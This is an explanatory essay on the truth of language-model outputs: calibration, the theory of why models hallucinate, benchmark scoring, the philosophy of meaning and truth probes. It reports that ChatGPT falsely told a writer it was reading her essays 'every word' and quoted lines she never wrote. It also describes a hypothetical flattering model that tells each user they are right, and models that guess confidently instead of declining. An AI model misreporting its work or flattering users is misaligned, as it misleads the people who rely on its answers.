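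This fits the results when the models reasoned in writing before answering, since a model that needs several steps usually can't predict its answer in advance. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even though many individual attempts gave other answers. Many chat models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after further training on example answers but became much worse after training on preferences between answers.

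Calibration of this kind depends on the training text. The right answer usually follows a trivia question, but when most writers get a question wrong, as with the myth about bats, the same training would produce confident errors.

Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding which answers have the same meaning. Wagner and Abend ask where an answer like "probably heads" belongs. A long answer may make ten claims, only nine of which match another answer. If researchers fix the possible meanings in advance, some probability will fall on texts that fit none of them, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls unexpressed mass.

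### Asking for a number

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence in an answer. If it writes "Canberra, 90%", the stated confidence c is 0.9. Wagner and Abend favour this approach because the probability is then part of the answer and can itself be accurate or inaccurate. It also works with commercial models whose makers do not reveal token probabilities.

Researchers often grade stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

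> p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c equals p. A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c, and it is small for answers that are almost certainly right, so the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

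Newer models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and stated an average confidence of 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% on average but was right 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time and stated 89%. However, a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 98% for every answer and is right 97% of the time looks well calibrated, but those statements don't help a reader find the 3% that are wrong.

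A model's stated probabilities can be very inaccurate on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged about 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. This selection favours problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated, so the gap may be smaller for open problems in general. However, a mathematician might want a model to choose problems in this way.

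A weakness of stated confidence is that a model produces "90%" by the same process as an answer such as "Canberra", so people's habit of writing round, confident numbers can influence the figure it gives. Whether any of these numbers is a credence depends on what belief requires.

### Why a good model of text makes errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model whose sentence probabilities fit its data well must write false statements at a rate that depends on how hard it is to distinguish valid statements from errors.

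They start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For a question about someone's birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are errors. They assume that the training data contain no errors. This makes the result stronger, since mistakes in the data would only add to the model's own.

Next, they set up a classification problem. Half of the items are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for these items if we label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

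> err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_class is the share of items that it misclassifies, and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the difference between the share of the model's probability and the share of the training data that lie above the threshold.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the errors as valid. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training data. A calibrated model must then give about a tenth of its probability to texts below the threshold. There are few valid texts, and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of this probability goes to other errors. The model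 therefore writes errors about a fifth of the time, which is twice the classifier's error rate of a tenth and explains the factor of 2.

For birthdays, |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on a fifth of the items, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some constant, and rescaling the rest to match, would lower the loss. A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then model its training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that errors are inevitable for well-trained base models but not for language models in general.

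Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least about the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much had not been seen. The bound is weaker with less data, because a correction term lowers it by about 12 percentage points with a million examples but by only half a point with a billion.

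Errors can come from the way text is split into tokens as well as from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, because it receives the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

Kalai and colleagues note that their proof does not rely on next-word prediction. It applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, including one that produces whole sentences at once. The proof also works for any division of texts into valid and invalid, so it concerns truth only if we choose to count false statements as errors. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had even less to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version counts a statement as a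 fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that is not in Wikipedia.

The theorem also implies that a calibrated model that rarely writes errors must give most valid texts a higher probability than most errors. However, the errors in the classification problem are chosen at random, so a model could give a low probability to "The capital of Australia is Wagga Wagga" and hundreds of other wrong answers, and still give a high probability to the popular wrong answer, "Sydney".

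### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" where it would otherwise make something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's guess at a birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

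A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" scores 0. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

> p − k(1 − p)

which is above 0 only if p is greater than k / (k + 1). With a penalty of 1 point, it pays to answer when p is above 0.5, and with a penalty of 9 points, when p is above 0.9. To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the penalty should be t / (1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 0.75. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to test systems that look up documents, so answering pays only above 0.8. A system that is 60% sure would expect to lose a full point by answering, since 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.

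A small penalty for wrong answers may not change whether a model should answer. In the Spanish entrance examination for medical specialists, a wrong answer loses a third of the points that a right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 0.25. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) observes that models whose least confident answers are still right a third of the time never gain by leaving a question blank.

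Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of ordinary tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never declined to answer, even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold at which answering was worth the risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, all ten models did better under high penalties when the researchers used that threshold and the models' stated confidence to decide which questions to decline. Even then, every model's average score was negative, so it would have done better to decline every question. This suggests that instructions alone will not stop the guessing, and that developers would have to use scores that penalize wrong answers in training or in choosing which models to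 release.

### Rewards on whole answers

Some of post-training still uses the next-token objective. When engineers train a model on example answers, they raise the probability of each token in those answers, as in pretraining. Much of it, however, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer y to a prompt x and a program gives the answer a reward r(x, y). A common objective is to maximize

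> average of r(x, y) − β · D(model ‖ starting model)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here from the model's starting probabilities, and β sets how much weight it gets. Because the reward is for the whole answer, and there may be no existing text for it to match, the objective is no longer only next-token prediction.

Reinforcement learning also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose that for some kind of question the most likely answer is right 60% of the time and the second most likely is right the other 40%. Next-token training favours a model that gives the two answers in those proportions. If a checker awards 1 point for each right answer, that model scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while a model that always gives the most likely answer scores 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model toward always giving the most likely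 answer. Its semantic entropy would then fall toward zero, even though it would still be wrong 40% of the time.

Wagner and Abend conclude that calling such a model overconfident because of its output probabilities is a category error, since nobody should have expected those probabilities to match its chance of being right. This seems correct for models trained to give their best answer, but it does not apply to the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. Those models' probabilities did match their chance of being right, and the theory explains why.

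A reward that applies to whole answers may or may not depend on truth. One test is to imagine two equally fluent and appealing answers, one true and one false, and ask whether they would get different rewards.

When a model is trained on human preferences, a true sentence and an otherwise similar false one get different rewards only if the rater can tell which is true. Few raters can check the date of an obscure treaty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings inherit this preference. Training on preferences can still make models more truthful where raters know the facts. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

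Automatic checks differ in whether they reward truth. A program that checks whether an answer has fewer than 100 words gives the same reward to true and false answers. One that runs tests on computer code rewards code that works, which is a kind of correctness, though code is not usually true or false. A program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution rewards truth, but it may give full marks for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Checks that use an answer key also depend on the key being correct. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, a checker with the old key would still reward "Canberra".

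Engineers can also make the reward depend on confidence. In *CalibraRL* (2026), an answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, minus a Brier penalty:

> r = (2y − 1) − λ(c − y)²

Here y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the model's confidence in the answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, a wrong answer gets −1.81 when the confidence is 0.9 and −1.09 when it is 0.3. Both parts of this reward depend on whether the answer is right, which the program decides by comparing the answer with a list of accepted ones.

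## Whether the sentences a model produces have truth values

Suppose a user asks Claude, a chat model made by Anthropic, for the capital of Spain, and it writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain." In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) ask whether this string of letters is an English sentence and whether it expresses a true proposition. For the string to say something true, the marks must be English words and not just look like them, "Madrid" must refer to the city, and "Spain" must refer to the country. If a word has two senses or depends on context, something must determine which reading applies. The whole string must also be truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false, and Madrid must in fact be the capital. The last condition is a matter of geography, but most of the others belong to metasemantics, the study of what gives words their meanings.

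### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. If both premises are true, the string about Madrid expresses no proposition and is neither true nor false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with sentences that have more than one possible meaning. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that a flying mammal is stuck there. Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Understood that way, her sentence would be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

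In another case, Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old she babysits. He is 130 cm tall, and the average for his age is between 102 and 109 cm. Her sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-old boys and false if it compares him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that her intention determines which comparison she is making. They also hold that when she says "There is something in the boot," her intention must determine which variety of English she is speaking, because a boot is footwear in Canada but can also be the storage space of a car in Britain.

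They add a general argument, because many sentences contain no ambiguous word like "bat" or "boot". Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and any string would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. English words get their meanings from conventions that could have been different, so a speaker must somehow pick out the English ones. She need not do this consciously. Sita's intention can be implicit, consisting in the fact that a thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". But her intention is not enough by itself. Among Canadians in Toronto, she can't use "boot" to mean part of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

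These cases show that something besides the string must determine its reading. It is less clear that this must be an intention, because Sita's intentions come with other facts, such as which variety of English she learned and what the conversation was about. If someone has just asked how Malik compares with the other children in his class, the question supplies the comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for this, saying that a model's use of "tall" is indeterminate unless it takes over a meaning from the user's prompt. This is a large exception, since most of what a chat model writes is a response to a prompt.

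### Whether models lack the intentions

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to how models process text. Models divide text into tokens without regard to which pieces have meanings, and they give the letters "bat" the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. So even if that vector caused a model to write "bat", it could not make the word mean the animal rather than the cricket bat, or the reverse.

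This is true of the vector the computation starts with, but later layers change it. Stone and Stojnić's example is "racket". During training, the word's vectors move one way in texts about tennis and another way in texts about noise, because that helps to predict "serve" and "fault" in the first and "din" and "banging" in the second. As evidence that models separate word senses, they cite studies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, but newer models also compute vectors that vary with context. If Sita's implicit intention is just that one of two distinct internal states led to her word, a model might have something similar.

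Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these states only distinguish patterns of words, and that nothing connects one of them with flying mammals. They also argue that a model cannot encode that its vectors stand for words, because engineers use the same network design for proteins and brain scans. However, this argument is about the design, and a trained model also has weights, which are very different in a model trained on proteins and one trained on English.

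They also argue from the randomness of sampling. Sita can word her subway directions to New York University in several ways, but all of them describe the same route. A model that samples its tokens can give incompatible answers to the same question on different runs. That is a reason to doubt that the model knows the answer, but not a reason to doubt that its answers mean anything. A quiz contestant who guesses on Monday that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and on Tuesday that it is Canberra, has given a false answer and then a true one.

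Stone and Stojnić make a better case for the second premise, although they reject the conclusion. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, on which a speaker intends to affect what a hearer thinks by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. A chat model's post-training instead rewards texts that raters would tend to prefer, and these rewards need not consistently favour texts expressing any particular proposition. A model trained to flatter might tell users who favour P that P is right, and users who favour Q that Q is right. Intending something also commits a person to it and rules out some alternatives. Stone and Stojnić doubt that choosing text for its expected reward involves such a commitment.

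Cappelen and Dever reject the premise because they hold that ChatGPT has intentions, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that they don't explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where Grice went wrong. Anyone who thinks the sentence about Madrid is true would therefore do better to show that it can be true without an intention behind it.

### Words that refer through their history

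In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply to a related argument, that models' words cannot refer to anything outside text because models have only strings of symbols. They describe a logic student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His message is about Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantive thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

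Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a community of speakers. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H₂O, and this was so even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry. Similarly, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

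A language model that learns from the sentence Luke read receives a string with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world is no special obstacle to reference, and that reference depends on whether a model belongs to the relevant community of speakers. They think the ordinary way models converse is evidence that models belong, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They compare a model with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned English entirely through a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But people may count Izzy as a speaker because he is a human being who wants to get out.

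Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference from a community requires an intention. Kripke said that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when he calls the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, provided it demands no more than we expect of children, and they leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to speak as others do would not determine which kind of bat the word "bat" refers to in a sentence about a bat in the window.

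In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed to explain reference without intentions. They thought that philosophers had built peculiarly human features into their theories of reference, and that metasemantics should drop those features before anyone applies it to machines. On their proposal, a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name in the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. A natural repair is to trace the source of the particular occurrence, since the name in this answer came from the customer's records and not from articles about boxing. Cappelen and Dever would have to extend their proposal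 to allow this, because it mentions only training.

A model's sentences could also get their meaning by copying. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is as meaningful as the original, although photocopiers intend nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call meaning that comes from copying "derivative" and meaning that comes directly from an author "basic". They argue that even long stretches of new text from a language model can have derivative meaning. A simpler program that picks each word separately, by its frequency, could produce meaningful words but not meaningful sentences. They think a language model differs from such a program because it is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

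Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that the strings a model produces are meaningful. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose texts have exactly the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same strings. They argue that the model therefore responds to the statistics of the text and not to whether anyone can understand it. They may be right about how the model works, but this does not show that its strings are meaningless. The two models are like the people on the two planets in Putnam's Twin Earth example, who, before chemistry, could be alike inside and still mean different things by "water". An externalist can say that one model writes English and the other writes English*.

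Some philosophers think a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, which a model could learn from text alone. On this view, a system means *and* by "and" if it moves from two statements to their conjunction, and from the conjunction to each statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic switch called an AND-gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, so the pattern amounts to conjunction only if what it joins already expresses propositions. This is a fair objection to relying on inference alone, but if a model's other words get their meanings from their history, "and" can have propositions to join.

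### Convention without intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that the first premise fails for people too. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false, and she loses the point even if everyone realizes what happened, although she did not intend to say "rats" or to talk about rats. In another of their cases, a doctor means to remind his child about a school test and accidentally texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly say that he was following instructions.

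They explain such cases by how people produce words. A speaker's brain selects an item from a mental dictionary, and the resulting sound is an occurrence of the selected word. Which word the item is depends on a chain of earlier uses leading back to the word's coining. The "racket" that means a tennis racket goes back through French to Arabic, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. The aardvark's name is also a separate word, newly coined, even though its spelling already existed.

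The same account gives the right result for Sita, because she selected the word for the animal, so her case doesn't show that meaning needs an intention. The slip about rats distinguishes between the two explanations, because the contestant selected a word she did not intend, and that word still determines what she said.

In Stone and Stojnić's view, a trained model also selects words whose histories go back through its training text to the same origins. When it produces an English word, the conventions of English determine what the word means. They compare the model with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules of chess. They therefore call meaning a low bar. A program that stitched together passages from a collection of texts would also produce meaningful sentences, and a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful without being accurate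 or useful.

Words that depend on context are harder. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle these as well, mainly using pronouns as examples. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him," the pronoun refers to Phil if the sentence presents the poke as a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if it presents the two as similar acts. They also discuss "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Hearers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the sentence has just mentioned a woman. It does little to help if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher. This is good evidence that a rule can override a speaker's intention, at least for sentences of this form.

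But the rule applies only when the two halves have a definite relation, and the sentence about Phil allows two relations. If nothing in the surrounding text or in the process that produced the sentence favours one of them, nothing seems to settle whom Liz poked. The same may be true of "Malik is quite tall" when a model writes it without any context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may well be right that such sentences lack a truth value.

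Their general conclusion does not follow from these cases. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has one reading that any English speaker would recognize, even though there are other places called Madrid. The string could mean something else in some possible language, but the model learned from English text and is answering a question in English. This connects its words to English conventions at least as firmly as the contestant's schooling connected her slip to them.

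Hattiangadi and Schoubye must also explain why chatbot output seems meaningful and why people learn from it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. On their view, nothing makes "bat" in that answer mean the animal. Instead, the user pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer and chooses the interpretation that fits the question and is likely to teach her something. They call the result ersatz meaning. It can lead to true beliefs and even knowledge, just as a geologist can learn from layers of rock even though they have no linguistic meaning.

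The pretence has to follow the conventions of English, however, so a reader who took "bat" to mean an umbrella would be getting it wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, so an editor checking a chatbot's answers would mark the same ones wrong on either view. The remaining disagreement is about whether the sentence itself has its conventional meaning or the reader supplies that meaning.

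*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) concludes that whether a model's words represent the world depends on the framework one adopts. On some frameworks, it is enough that people take up the words and use them. Others also require intentions or causal links behind the words. These frameworks are not all equally good, because one that requires intentions gives the wrong result for the contestant who said "rats".

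### Sentences that can be true and sentences that express beliefs

A meaningful declarative sentence might still not be truth-apt, and philosophers argued in the 1990s about what more it needs. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, defends a view he calls minimalism, which sets only two conditions, neither of which refers to the mind of whoever wrote the sentence. The sentence must have the right grammar, so that it can follow "not", "if" or "she believes that", and its use must be subject to standards of warrant, which are agreed standards for when someone is entitled to say it. Sentences about ethics and comedy meet both conditions, and so does the sentence about Madrid. It can follow "if", as in "if Madrid is the capital of Spain, then the embassies are there", and an atlas is good enough warrant for saying it.

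Jackson and colleagues argue that truth-aptness, the capacity to be true or false, is not as thin a notion as minimalists suppose, but they take no side on whether truth itself is. In Wright's account, the objection begins from the commonplace that to assert something is to profess a belief. David Hume held that no belief by itself moves anyone to act. If someone who sincerely says "Stealing is wrong" expresses a state that moves people to act, that state is not a belief, and the sentence may not be truth-apt, even though it looks like a statement of fact.

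Wright replies that philosophers still disagree about whether a belief can motivate by itself, so it can't be a commonplace that assertions always profess beliefs in this narrow sense. The commonplace is only that an assertion professes a commitment, which people can doubt or argue for. He is willing to reserve the word "belief" for a narrower class of commitments if somebody can say what distinguishes that class.

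If a sentence can be true or false only when it is linked to belief, a sceptic about chatbots might argue that models have no beliefs, so their sentences are neither true nor false. This argument depends on whether the link must hold for each producer of a sentence or only for the sentence in the language. The link cannot require each producer to believe what the sentence says. If a man lies to a tourist by saying "The museum is closed today" when it is open, he doesn't believe the sentence, but it is still false.

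The sceptic could require only that the producer be able to have beliefs. The liar meets this condition, and a model might not. But the argument about ethics does not support this condition. It concerns the kind of state that people express when they sincerely use a certain kind of sentence. For sentences about capitals that state is belief, and this is a fact about English and its speakers, whoever or whatever produced a particular occurrence. Any link to belief is therefore more plausibly found in the language than in the producer. The sentence about Madrid then passes even the stricter test, provided that the model produced an occurrence of that sentence.

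Wright also distinguishes between a sentence having truth-apt content and a speaker asserting that content. When someone says "I name this ship the *Marie Celeste*", her sentence has truth-apt content, since it can follow "if", but she is not reporting that she names the ship. She makes the sentence true by saying it. So a model's sentences could be true or false even if the model asserts nothing.

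### Some hard cases

Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, change the example to tracks that look like an English sentence. All of these philosophers agree that the ant says nothing by leaving such tracks. Their reasons differ, and include that the ant has no intention to communicate, no place in a community of speakers and no stock of words to select from. A model differs from the ant at least in that its output depends on how people use words. If people had called the Spanish capital "Matrit", the ant would have walked the same way, but a model trained on the resulting texts would have written "Matrit".

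A half-generated sentence such as "Madrid is the capital of" is neither true nor false, because it does not yet express a proposition. But an unfinished string can look complete. Suppose a length limit stops a model's answer about a frozen lake after "The ice is safe", when the next words might have been "only in January". If a person is interrupted there, we can ask what she was going to say, and it would be unfair to accuse her of having called the ice safe. A model may have some estimate of its answer before it begins, but with sampling there may be no fact about exactly which words would have come next. On a view like Stone and Stojnić's, it seems best to treat the string as a sentence only if the text really ends there. A skater who reads it on the screen will reasonably take it as finished, and if the ice is thin, she has read something false.

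Stone and Stojnić take their longest example from a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word," and then quoted lines that she had not written. The program had not retrieved her essays. Two words in its answer depend on context for their reference. "Them" borrows its reference from her question, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. The reference of "I" is less clear, since it could be the model, the whole program, or the character that the program presents to users. But none of these had read the essays, so the sentence is false whichever one "I" refers to.

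ChatGPT also called one of the essays "stunning". Stone and Stojnić note that people normally use this word to express their own response to something they have seen or read. The speaker may matter here, because even a critic could not properly call an essay stunning without having read it. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the sentence has its ordinary meaning and that the chatbot cannot do what that meaning requires of a speaker. Whether the sentence is false or merely improper depends on one's view of judgments of taste in general, about which philosophers have long disagreed.

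Fiction puts pressure on Wright's minimalism, because there are plainly right and wrong things to say about the characters in a novel. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, suggests that the sentences in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* are true only if there really is a town of that name with the people she describes. There is not, so they are mostly untrue, though what entitles a reader to repeat them is only that they agree with the novel. If a user asks for a story and the model writes "Dorothea moved to Middlemarch in the spring," the same account applies, and nobody has grounds to complain that the sentence is untrue. It would be different if the user had asked for a biography. (Some philosophers treat everything that chatbots write as a kind of fiction, but that is a view about what a model does with its sentences.)

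Names without bearers also appear when nobody wants fiction, as when a chatbot cites a book that does not exist. Timothy Williamson had raised the similar case of "Eldorado is crowded", said by someone who believes in the legendary city. Some philosophers hold, as Strawson did about the king of France, that such a sentence is neither true nor false. Wright is willing to leave that open, but he points out that the sentence has enough content for people to believe it by mistake, and that any reason to think it true must include a reason to think that Eldorado exists. Both points also apply to a sentence about the argument of an invented book. Whether or not that sentence is false, it is not true, and a librarian can show this by finding that there is no such book.

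A machine-written proof is perhaps the hardest case for the view that meaning requires a producer's intentions. Suppose a model writes a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepts it. The conjecture is that one can always get from any corner of a polyhedron (a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) to any other along fairly few edges, where the number needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces.

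In Lean's formal language, every expression is explicitly defined or is one of a few basic notions. A part of the program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules. Much of what a person or a model writes in a Lean proof is instructions for building these steps, which work or fail but have no truth value, whereas the theorem the proof establishes is true or false. The theorem contains no ambiguous word like "bat" and no hidden comparison as in "tall", so its meaning does not depend on what the writer intended. The kernel's check is also the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

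People have already fixed what the symbols in the formulas mean by writing definitions, and the theorem follows from those definitions whether or not anybody reads the proof. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the formulas get an ersatz meaning from the mathematicians who read them, but it would be strange to hold that the same formula is true when a mathematician types it and has no truth value when a model does.

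The kernel cannot check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. Somebody has to compare the definitions of "polyhedron", "edge" and other terms with what mathematicians mean by those words. If a definition included shapes that are not polyhedra, Lean could accept a valid proof of a true theorem that did not settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

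## What probes for truth find inside a model

Mácha argues that a language model has no unit that stands for a proposition and so has nothing to mark as true or false. Several companies publish their models' weights, so researchers can test this claim by running a model and recording its activations. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, in this case whether a statement is true.

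### How a probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements whose truth values they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run each statement through the model and save the activations at one token in one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per statement. The probe then computes

> p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

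Here h is the list of activations, usually after subtracting the average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into p, a number between 0 and 1. If h were just (2, −1) and w were (0.5, −1), the sum would be 2 and p would be about 0.88. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model's own weights don't change.

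Each list of activations is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and w gives a direction in that space. Researchers call the direction a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

Researchers normally take the activations from the end of the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain why with the example "The earth is round". Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "The" cannot depend on the rest of the sentence, while those at "round", or at the full stop after it, can depend on all of it. If every statement ends with a full stop, any difference between the activations at two full stops must come from the words before them. A probe can therefore detect something about the whole statement from the activations at a single token.

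Marks and Tegmark (2023) show in *The Geometry of Truth* that the model itself relies on information at the end of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled as true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer with those from the Toronto run, and recorded how far the answer shifted toward "TRUE". Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, where the prompts differed, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They also had a large effect at the end of the statement, although the words and punctuation there were the same in both prompts.

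A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand statements, even a random one, so a good score on the training statements is little evidence that the probe detects truth. Researchers therefore test probes on new statements, preferably of a different kind.

### The first truth directions

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without labels. They paired statements with their negations, so that exactly one statement in each pair was true, and looked for a direction along which the two lay far apart. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) credits them with showing that activations can carry the right truth value even when the model writes a wrong answer. Without labels, the method cannot determine which end of the direction is true. For this reason, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which also works from pairs of true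 and false statements, identifies its direction only up to sign.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements, labeled true or false, on six topics, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained small neural networks as probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well on the new topic, which suggested that they had found something more general than facts about the training topics.

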